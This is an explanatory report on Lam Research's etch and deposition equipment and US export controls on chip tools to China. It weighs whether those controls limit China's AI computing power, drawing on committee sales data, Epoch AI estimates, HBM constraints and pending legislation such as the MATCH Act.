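# Lam Research in the debate over chipmaking-equipment controls and China's AI computing power

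## What Lam makes and which sales to China are restricted

Lam Research is a US company based in Fremont, California, that makes semiconductor manufacturing equipment ("chip tools" from here on), the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips. China is one of its largest markets, accounting for 35% of its revenue in the quarter to September 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). Since 2020, and much more broadly since October 2022, the US government has required licences for a growing list of chip-tool sales to China. One main aim is to hold back China's production of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence.

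People disagree about whether refusing to sell China machines like Lam's can limit how many AI chips it makes. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts China's AI chip output in 2026 at 1–2% of what US companies produce, and attributes much of the gap to the controls. Some critics say the rules still let too many machines through. Others worry that lost sales weaken US equipment makers.

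Five toolmakers sell an estimated 80–85% of the world's chip tools: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The estimate comes from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which collected sales data from all five for a 2025 report. Lam's main businesses are etch (removing material from a wafer in a pattern) and deposition (adding thin layers to it). Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp*, an investor profile, ranks Lam first in the world in etch and second in deposition. Lam also sells cleaning machines, spare parts, upgrades and refurbished older tools.

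Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, names Applied Materials as the main competitor in deposition, and Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Hitachi as the main ones in etch. Two smaller suppliers of deposition tools, ASM International and South Korea's Wonik IPS, compete in particular techniques. So if the US blocks a sale by Lam, a Chinese factory may still be able to buy a similar machine from Japan or South Korea. But a chipmaker must test and tune each new machine before production, and Lam Research notes that customers generally keep the supplier they have qualified for a given production step.

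### Etch, deposition and lithography

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers by repeating a short cycle hundreds of times. Deposition covers the wafer with a thin film. Lithography then prints a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. Etch removes the film wherever the coating has left it exposed, which transfers the pattern to the film.

Light sets the limit on how fine a printed pattern can be. Engineers measure fineness by pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch a single exposure can print is

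pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives a floor of about 71 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. With their usual NA of 0.33 the floor is about 20 nm. Real fabs work somewhat above both limits.

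Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has sold none to China. The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block the sales in 2019. Chinese fabs therefore usually rely on etch and deposition to make finer patterns than DUV can print.

### Doubling a pattern without EUV

The technique is self-aligned double patterning. Take lines that a DUV machine has printed at a pitch of 80 nm:

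1. Etch the lines until each is 20 nm wide, with gaps of 60 nm between them.
2. Deposit a film 20 nm thick over everything, including the sides of the lines.
3. Etch straight down by 20 nm. This clears the film from the tops of the lines and from the floor between them. The film on the sides stands much taller than 20 nm, so it survives as a pair of thin walls, or spacers, one on each side of every line.
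4. Etch away the original lines with a chemistry that leaves the spacers alone.
5. Use the spacers as a stencil and etch their pattern into the material below.

Each printed line has left two spacers. The spacers and the gaps between them are all 20 nm wide, so the pitch is now 40 nm. A second round, with lines trimmed to 10 nm and a film 10 nm thick, reduces the pitch to 20 nm.

Each round of spacer-based patterning adds one deposition and several etches but doesn't require a finer exposure. The fab usually needs extra exposures to cut the spacers where they loop around the ends of the lines. Film thickness must also be controlled more precisely because it sets the width of the finished line, so a 1 nm error in a 10 nm film changes the line's width by 10%. Lam Research's Striker family of machines deposits this sort of film a few layers of atoms at a time, and the company lists spacer-based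 patterning among the machines' uses.

(These pitches are not the "nodes" of industry shorthand. A node such as "7 nm" is a rough label for a generation of chips, and no single feature on the chip need measure 7 nm.)

China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), uses DUV and multiple patterning to make 7 nm chips, including AI chips designed by the Chinese technology company Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls multiple patterning critical to that production in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, its analysis of the December 2024 rules. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that its DUV machines could reach 3–5 nm only in combination with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that too few of the chips would then probably work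 for production to be profitable. ASML has a commercial interest in playing down what its DUV machines can do, but its point about deposition and etching agrees with the arithmetic above. Without EUV, a fab needs more of the equipment Lam sells for each wafer it finishes, which is why that equipment matters in the debate over AI chips even though it doesn't print patterns.

### Etch and deposition in stacked memory

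An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep its processor from sitting idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with a stack of DRAM chips (the ordinary working memory of computers) placed beside the processor. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

The chips in a stack exchange data through vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias. To make them, a fab etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, deposits thin insulating and barrier layers on the walls, and fills the holes with copper by electroplating. It then thins the wafer from the back to expose the copper and joins one chip to the next. A hole with sloping walls or a bubble in the copper can ruin a connection, and one defective chip can make the whole stack unusable.

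Lam makes machines for both etching and copper plating. Its Syndion tools etch deep into silicon, and Lam Research's *SABRE 3D*, a company article of July 2026, describes SABRE 3D as a copper-plating tool for advanced packaging, which joins chips together. Lithography matters less for HBM than for logic chips (processors). CSIS notes that the US memory maker Micron did not plan to start using EUV lithography until 2025 and was still competitive. Etch and deposition tools are therefore a larger part of what a government could withhold from a Chinese HBM producer. However, industry sources told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers were advancing faster in etch and deposition than in lithography.

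### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Legally, most of them are licence requirements. They amount to a ban when BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", but are much looser when it decides case by case.

Much depends on a definition. US rules treat a chip as "advanced-node" if it is

- a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below,
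- a NAND chip (the memory that stores data in phones and drives) with 128 or more layers, or
- a DRAM chip with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

The third DRAM test is meant to cover HBM. The threshold for logic chips is set at the point where the industry moved to a more complex, three-dimensional transistor, and AI processors are on the advanced side of that threshold.

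Country-wide controls restrict a tool's sale to anyone in China. They cover more than three dozen chokepoint tools and related items. A chokepoint is something China needs, cannot yet make well enough, and can buy only from a few countries that are able to refuse the sale. BIS has limited this list to tools needed only for advanced production. Many etch and deposition machines are node-agnostic, meaning that they work for both older and advanced chips, and BIS restricts these only for certain buyers. CSIS explains that one aim of the policy has been to limit the damage to US companies by letting them keep selling for less advanced production.

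Entity-based controls restrict sales to named companies or facilities. The main one is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Suppliers need a licence to export essentially anything under US jurisdiction to a listed Chinese chipmaker, including spare parts.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer does with the machine, whether or not the buyer is on a restricted list. A US company needs a licence to send almost anything to a fab in China that makes advanced-node chips. Work on chip tools is another restricted use, so parts for a Chinese rival of Lam can also need a licence. The weak point is that these controls apply only when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, of the restricted use, and Chinese buyers have an obvious motive to conceal it.

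The rules also bar US citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced-node production in China without a licence, even where no US-made product changes hands. For a toolmaker, this covers servicing machines already installed in the fab, which need regular maintenance to keep running well.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, because the controls would achieve little if buyers could get the same machine from a factory outside the United States. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips, on the ground that TSMC's fabs relied on US tools. The December 2024 version goes further and can reach any chip tool that contains even one chip made with US tools, as practically every complex machine does. One branch of it applies to the tools on the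 country-wide list, and the other to a longer list of tools when the buyer is one of certain companies on the Entity List.

The rule exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A Lam machine from the company's Malaysian factory therefore needs the same licence as one from California, while Tokyo Electron, Lam's closest Japanese rival, can ship from Japan under Japanese law. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted country-wide controls on the most advanced tools similar to the American ones. But as of the committee's 2025 report, neither had matched the US restrictions on selling and servicing all types of tools for listed companies.

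### The rules from 2020 to 2024

In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List on lenient terms. The presumption of denial covered only tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and BIS judged everything else case by case. The committee obtained one toolmaker's record of applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates from January 2021 to December 2024. BIS had approved 110 of the 196 applications and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The data do not identify the machines, but the committee thinks they were very likely not advanced.

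In **October 2022**, the Biden administration moved from restricting particular companies to restricting whole technologies. It restricted advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and introduced the end-use controls and the limits on support by US persons. In December, it also added Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest NAND maker, to the Entity List.

By **October 2023**, Japan and the Netherlands had begun to issue their own controls on chipmaking tools. The US update that month dealt mainly with chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The update also added detail to the rules on tools.

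The December 2024 update affected Lam's product lines most directly. BIS banned the sale to China of HBM above a set bandwidth for its size. In practice, this allows only HBM2, which dates from 2016, and only under certain conditions. BIS also added advanced machines for making through-silicon vias to the country-wide list, and it lengthened the list of node-agnostic tools that certain buyers need a licence to get, explicitly to make multiple patterning harder. The same package widened the foreign direct product rule and added 140 entities to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries.

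### Which of Lam's sales need a licence

Under these rules the answer depends on the machine and the buyer together.

| Type of tool | Unlisted fab in China making only older chips | Fab in China making advanced-node chips | Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed only for advanced chips | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Node-agnostic | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| For older chips only | No licence | Licence | Licence |

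The December 2024 package created an exception for certain listed fabs, and CSIS reports that BIS applied it to XMC, a memory maker in YMTC's group. Samsung and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had long received US tools at their Chinese plants under a general authorisation, until BIS withdrew it with effect from December 31, 2025. The "China" revenue in Lam's accounts includes sales to foreign-owned fabs there as well as to Chinese ones.

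Most of the argument is about the two "no licence" cells. The House Select Committee on the CCP confirms that unlisted Chinese companies outside advanced production can buy node-agnostic and older tools without a licence. The node-agnostic list includes etchers, deposition tools and cleaning tools, which are Lam's three product lines. Lam therefore needs no licence from BIS to ship an etcher to an unlisted fab that makes 28 nm chips, but would need one to send the same machine to SMIC.

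## The case that equipment controls limit China's AI computing power

The argument for restricting chip tools predates the 2022 rules. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan (2021) proposed that the United States and its allies refuse to sell China the tools, materials and software that only they could supply. China then had a small amount of 14 nm production, three generations behind the leaders. Khan expected that capacity to stop growing or even shrink, leaving China to import its advanced chips.

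Khan wanted that dependence mainly as leverage. The United States would let China buy chips for civilian uses but withhold them from the military, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators. Washington later restricted sales of the best AI chips to the whole country, which made the tool controls more important. Tool controls mostly affect who makes China's chips while it can import them, but when it can't, they help determine how much AI computing power, or compute, it has.

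IAPS and McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, put compute at the centre of their versions. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was testifying to a House subcommittee after working on export controls at the White House and the State Department, so the testimony partly assesses its author's own work. The shared argument has five premises:

1. Frontier AI needs large and growing numbers of advanced chips.
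2. Making those chips takes tools that China cannot yet build.
3. Only the United States and a few allies build them.
4. Those countries can refuse to sell, and can do it together.
5. China will need longer to replace the tools than the period in which a lead in AI matters.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors and cites estimates that training a model could take millions by 2030. As evidence of how long China might need to catch up, IAPS points out that ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion getting EUV lithography to market, and McGuire cites ASML's chief executive as saying China is 10–15 years from matching the company's best machines. Judging whether ten years is long enough requires a forecast of when AI will matter most.

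Nearly all of this evidence on timing concerns lithography, which Lam doesn't sell.

### Etch and deposition as chokepoints

Khan treated lithography as the best target. Each type of lithography machine serves a known range of nodes, so a government can target specific nodes, and a fab that can't get the machine has no reason to buy the tools that go with it. Restricting the other tools was a fallback in case the Dutch refused to join. Khan expected this fallback to work for a shorter time, because China's best prospects of building its own tools lay outside lithography. Atomic layer etching, which removes material a few atoms at a time, is the only technique from Lam's main businesses on the brief's short list of significant chokepoints outside lithography.

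Khan still saw reasons to restrict every type of chokepoint tool if all the supplying countries agreed. China would then have to develop all the tools in parallel, and Washington could more easily ask the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales if American companies were giving up theirs.

The three governments' controls are uneven. China cannot buy EUV machines, but McGuire notes that it can still buy some of the DUV machines it needs to make advanced chips. Controls on etch and deposition therefore matter more than they would if the allies had followed Khan's advice and cut off lithography below a chosen node.

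Controls on chip-stacking tools are also easier to get around, because Lam has a large Japanese rival, Tokyo Electron. According to the research group Epoch AI, export controls cover Lam's machines for etching through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM, but not Tokyo Electron's. They cover both companies' machines for depositing the linings and filling the holes with copper. The premise that the allies refuse together is therefore currently false for the etching step.

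Chinese tools are the other possible substitute. McGuire says the five big toolmakers hold 100% of the market for advanced etch and deposition tools. That is an overstatement even without counting Chinese firms, because Lam's annual report names Hitachi and ASM International as competitors. In June 2026, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* said Chinese etch and deposition tools were already at or near the level that advanced chips require, but were probably slower and too few to replace Tokyo Electron's machines quickly. IAPS is more sceptical and says Chinese tools match foreign ones only in simpler work, such as packaging and testing.

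Part of this disagreement may come from mixing up two questions: whether a Chinese company can build one good machine, and whether it can equip a fab. Suppose a Chinese etcher cuts as accurately as Lam's but processes 60 wafers an hour against 100, and runs 70% of the time against 90%. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The fab would need

(100 × 0.9) / (60 × 0.7) ≈ 2.1

times as many machines, with the floor space and technicians to match. Multiple patterning, with its extra steps, makes the shortfall worse.

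China's toolmakers include Naura and AMEC, which both sell etch and deposition machines, and SiCarrier, a younger company with ties to Huawei. ChinaTalk does not specify which companies' machines it is referring to or which production steps they can handle. Epoch AI reports that Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder, a machine that joins chips copper to copper, in March 2026, but an unveiling is little evidence that chipmakers are using the machine in volume.

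Market share would be a better guide. McGuire puts Chinese toolmakers at 3.2% of the world market and 14% of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020. These figures are three years old and combine all types of tools, so they don't show whether Chinese toolmakers have a larger share in etch than in lithography. Neither McGuire nor ChinaTalk provides each company's current share in etch and deposition, which would do much to settle whether Lam's products are still a chokepoint.

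A fab also needs every type of tool. McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably do no better than 90 nm, a node that reached the market in 2004. SMIC isn't limited to Chinese equipment, because it already owns ASML lithography machines. Good Chinese etchers would be most useful to a fab that already has such machines.

### How many AI chips China makes

If the argument is right, China should be producing few AI chips despite wanting many more. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei could not meet demand from its customers in China.

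In its October 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP cited estimates for that year of 200,000 to 800,000 Huawei Ascend AI chips, compared with more than 14 million AI chips for US companies, a ratio of about 1.4% to 5.7%. McGuire rated China's best AI chip at 20% of the processing power of the best US one. Multiplying by that figure lowers the range to roughly 0.3% to 1.1%, though the adjustment is crude because neither side made only its best chips.

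Epoch AI has better figures for 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. To compare them, it converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its speed at low-precision arithmetic by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is still no more than 6%.

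(One caution about independence: Khan is among the people whom Epoch AI thanks for comments on the study.)

A comparison of Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other companies in both countries. The IAPS figure of 1–2% compares all US companies with what China produces domestically. The restriction to domestic production matters a good deal, as Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million Ascends by source of memory shows. The last column below multiplies Epoch AI's unit estimates by its ratings of about 0.76 H100-equivalents for the Ascend 910C and 0.5 for the two versions of the Ascend 950.

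| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

On these numbers, more than 40% of Huawei's compute this year depends on foreign HBM and only about 14% on Chinese HBM. Some of the processors are foreign too. In 2024, Huawei evaded US rules by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors beside South Korean memory. Chinese fabs, which tool controls are supposed to hold back, therefore made less of Huawei's output than the totals suggest. The weakest figures in the table are the smuggling estimates, which Epoch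 AI inferred from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative.

### High-bandwidth memory as the limit

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the US ban took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers: CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, and the much smaller XMC.

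Huawei has already adapted its chip designs to the HBM shortage. It gave the 950PR slower memory and intended the chip for the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the prompt. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. Producing the answer word by word requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT.

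Epoch AI separates the shortage of memory from the weakness of the chips by asking what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

For 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. For 2028 the factors are 11 and 9, which would still leave Huawei at around 1% of Nvidia's output. Memory supply is clearly the tighter limit today, but by 2028 compute per gigabyte would matter about as much.

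The improvement in memory depends on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. That expansion would require many etch and deposition machines. The forecast is too high if CXMT can't get them, but American restrictions on Lam will have changed little if Tokyo Electron or Chinese suppliers fill the orders. Lam's products probably matter more to China's supply of AI chips in HBM production than anywhere else.

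More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone would not bring Huawei close to Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considered a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and found that it would still reach 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going into HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12–18% of what Nvidia is due to make in 2028.

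The remaining handicap is in the processors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI takes a phone processor of 137 mm² with a yield of 70% as an example. At the same defect density, a chip of 665 mm² would yield about 18% and one of 400 mm² about 35%. Those are roughly the sizes of the processor dies in the 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei made them smaller. Better etch and deposition can lower D, but they can't remove the need for the extra steps that DUV imposes.

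### The gap in compute and the gap in models

The shortage shows in the size of China's data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of one of the country's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove and so how much power the computers could draw, and then estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill the buildings. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's data page for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

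Nearly all the chips at Horinger are 910Cs, which use TSMC processors and South Korean memory, so even this site is a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can do.

Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, by Epoch AI's estimate, but China's best open models are three or four months behind America's best public ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long the best downloadable models took to match the scores of publicly available closed models on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have better models that they haven't released.

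Both can be true because Chinese labs don't depend on Chinese chips alone. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the run still failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also found that DeepSeek was serving most of its users from Western hardware.

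A benchmark score also measures only one model, while compute determines how many models a country can train and how many people can use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this point when it predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the US kept a large lead in total computing capacity. This is a reasonable defence of the controls, but it weakens the first premise, because three months is a small lead for such a large advantage in chips, at least if the purpose is to keep China from having frontier models at all.

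### How much of the gap the tool controls explain

Neither gap measures the effect of the tool controls, because that would require knowing how many AI chips China would have made without them.

China was behind before the controls began. McGuire puts its most advanced logic production two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three generations behind in late 2025. The controls might explain the extra generation, but some of that lag could have happened anyway. Khan's brief describes how Intel fell behind its Asian rivals and how GlobalFoundries, another US chipmaker, gave up on anything beyond 12 nm. Both could buy any tool they wanted. Nvidia's output has also been growing fast, which lowers Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's even in a year when Huawei's nearly doubles.

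Other restrictions also affect these numbers. Huawei is short of HBM because of the US ban on the finished memory, while the tool controls affect how fast CXMT can make up the shortage. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales, by contrast, encourage Huawei to produce more by sending it Chinese customers. They can also affect China's computing power more than its domestic chip production does. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if the US allowed their export in 2026, would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Based on Epoch AI's figures, that shipment would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output this year, counting each H200 as one H100 because they do arithmetic at the same speed.

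The link between equipment controls and computing power is best supported for EUV lithography machines. Without them, SMIC cannot economically print transistors as densely as TSMC, so its chips are weaker. This is good evidence that equipment controls can limit computing power, but EUV machines are made by the Dutch company ASML, not Lam. The link is more speculative for etch and deposition equipment. McGuire thinks it is unclear whether China can make 5 nm chips without EUV and advanced American etch and deposition equipment, and expects very low yields if it does. The testimony does not separate the effect of losing Lam's machines from the effect of losing ASML's.

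## The case that permitted tool sales undermine the controls

People who want broader controls mostly accept that the existing ones have slowed China down, but they object to the machines that China can still buy. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that Chinese companies share equipment and know-how whenever Beijing wants them to, so rules that name particular buyers will always miss some. According to the committee, state-owned enterprises provided 69% of the five big toolmakers' China revenue in 2024.

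Its main remedy is a country-wide ban on any machine that can process 300 mm wafers, the size fabs use for most chips at 90 nm and below. The ban would cover much of what Lam sells.

### What the rules leave open

Some of Lam's etchers work for both older and more advanced chips. An unlisted fab that buys one without a licence could pass it to a company that cannot buy it directly, or use it to make more advanced chips than it told Lam it would.

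The best evidence that Chinese buyers exploit this gap comes from lithography. In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion machines. Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero in 2024, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The older model can also produce 7 nm chips, but the rules barred its sale only to certain advanced fabs. The committee suspects that some buyers diverted these machines to advanced production, though it does not trace any machine to one of those fabs.

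Unlisted companies can also take over a listed company's role. BIS put the Huawei-linked chipmaker Pengxinwei (PXW) on the Entity List in December 2022. PXW's owner, a company belonging to the Shenzhen city government, also owns the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu (PST). Those two stayed off US lists until December 2024, so they had two years to buy American machines without an entity-based licence.

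The looser Dutch and Japanese rules on listed companies leave another gap, particularly in servicing. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs, including some known to make advanced chips, to calibrate machines and replace worn parts.

The last gap in the controls is the sale of components to Chinese toolmakers. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their parts from other companies, so a Chinese toolmaker that can import parts has much less to invent. The committee wants to restrict these parts and extend the foreign direct product rule to all Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List. This gap mostly concerns Lam's Chinese competitors rather than its customers.

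### The committee's finding about Lam

The committee's sales data cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee did not investigate whether any sale was illegal, and says it does not claim that any toolmaker broke US, Dutch or Japanese law.

In the report, "restricted" companies are those on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits investment, or on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, plus their known affiliates. A sale to a restricted company therefore didn't always need a licence.

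From 2022 to early 2025, Lam earned nearly 4% of its worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that were already restricted when they bought, compared with about 2% for Applied Materials and 1% for KLA. Applied's figure uses a somewhat different definition. Lam's share reached 7.5% in 2023 and fell to around 3% in 2024.

As those sales fell, Lam's sales to a wider group rose. Companies that were restricted by February 2025, whether or not they had been when they bought, accounted for $1.7 billion of Lam's revenue in 2023 and $3.7 billion in 2024. That was 39% and then 59% of its China revenue. The committee does not give separate figures for companies restricted only after they bought, but subtraction gives an estimate if the already-restricted buyers all belong to the wider group:

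| Lam's customers in China | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already restricted when they bought | 29% ($1.3 billion) | 7% ($0.4 billion) |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 (inferred) | 10% ($0.4 billion) | 52% ($3.3 billion) |
| Not restricted by February 2025 (inferred) | 61% ($2.7 billion) | 41% ($2.6 billion) |

The dollar amounts are approximate, and the years are Lam's fiscal years, which end in June.

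The committee says Lam "may have" shifted sales from restricted companies to substitutes. It argues that growth in total China revenue does not explain the change, because the share from already-restricted companies fell by 22 percentage points while the wider group's share rose by 20.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because, if the wider group includes the already-restricted companies, moving a sale from one of them to a substitute in the group leaves the group's share unchanged. The share rose because companies restricted later bought about $2.8 billion more, while those already restricted bought only about $0.9 billion less. Replacing lost sales could therefore explain at most about a third of that $2.8 billion increase.

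The rest could be new fabs buying their first machines, which they tend to buy in large batches. Some toolmakers also told the committee that they shipped delayed 2021 and 2022 orders to China because customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023. Orders placed that early are unlikely to have been a response to the December 2022 listings.

Tokyo Electron offers a rough comparison because it could usually keep selling to companies on US lists, so its customers had less reason to buy through a substitute. Companies listed later accounted for about 30% of Tokyo Electron's China revenue in 2023 and 38% in 2024, excluding sales to buyers that were already restricted. Lam's equivalent share rose from about 14% to 56%. Ordinary growth at these companies probably explains some of Lam's increase, but the increase was so much larger than Tokyo Electron's that substitution remains plausible. However,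 the two toolmakers sell different mixes of machines, and Lam started from a lower share.

The DRAM maker CXMT is not on the Entity List, but the Pentagon added it to its own list in January 2025. Any sales Lam made to CXMT in 2023 and 2024 would therefore count as sales to a company restricted later, even if CXMT was expanding for its own reasons and not replacing another company. The committee says four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT but doesn't name the four.

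Sales figures by customer, with order dates and machine types, would do much to settle the matter. But Lam's motives matter less for policy than where its machines went. CXMT is central to China's plans for high-bandwidth memory, and the committee links SwaySure and PST to Huawei's chipmaking network. Even if Lam sold to them only because they were building fabs, the rules let potential suppliers of AI chips equip themselves before Washington acted.

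The figures do not show how many AI chips were made with these tools. The committee itself says China's advanced logic capacity has grown only a little since the controls began. New fabs take time to reach full production, so some effects of the 2024 sales may not have appeared by the time of its report.

### Sales by Tokyo Electron and ASML

In 2024, the three US toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were already restricted. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion of equipment, and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

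The committee reports that the US companies' sales to such buyers fell by 56% from 2022 to 2024, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. In a footnote, however, it contradicts this by reporting that the US companies' sales grew by 16%. The $786 million also includes the Applied Materials data, which use the different definition. Partial data for early 2025 suggest that the two foreign companies' sales declined slightly, though they remained above the 2022 level.

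ASML mostly sells lithography machines, so its total is weak evidence of whether foreign companies replaced Lam. Tokyo Electron is a better test because it competes directly with Lam. It sold more to already-restricted buyers than all three US companies combined. The committee does not break those sales down by machine, so some may have been coating tools or other equipment that Lam doesn't make. Still, entity-based controls appear to have restrained the American sellers much more than the Chinese buyers.

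### The Affiliates Rule and the Hua Hong letters

In September 2025, BIS tried to deal with substitute companies through its Affiliates Rule. If a company on the Entity List owned at least 50% of another company, the second would automatically face the same restrictions. So would any company in which the second held at least 50%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the US and China.

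Even if the rule had been in force, it would probably have missed the Shenzhen companies. It extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, but PXW did not own SwaySure or PST. All three had the same owner, so the rule would have reached SwaySure and PST only if BIS had also listed that owner. The committee says more broadly that Chinese companies can cooperate without any formal corporate link.

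In April 2026, the US government halted some shipments to Hua Hong, a large Chinese contract chipmaker, by sending letters to suppliers. Such letters let BIS require particular exporters to get a licence without first publishing a general rule. They are quick, but they bind only the companies that receive them, so a Japanese competitor may still be free to sell.

### The MATCH Act

That same month, members of Congress introduced a more ambitious response, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Backers of the Senate version include Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

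The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the bill as introduced, would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days, US agencies list the tools and Chinese facilities that the law covers.
2. Within 150 days, they certify that allied supplier countries have adopted matching controls, or name the countries that have not.
3. If any country has not, the United States extends its own controls to tools from that country.

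The agencies could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days. ChinaTalk describes the controls as nearly permanent because no president could remove them alone, but the bill would expire after five years.

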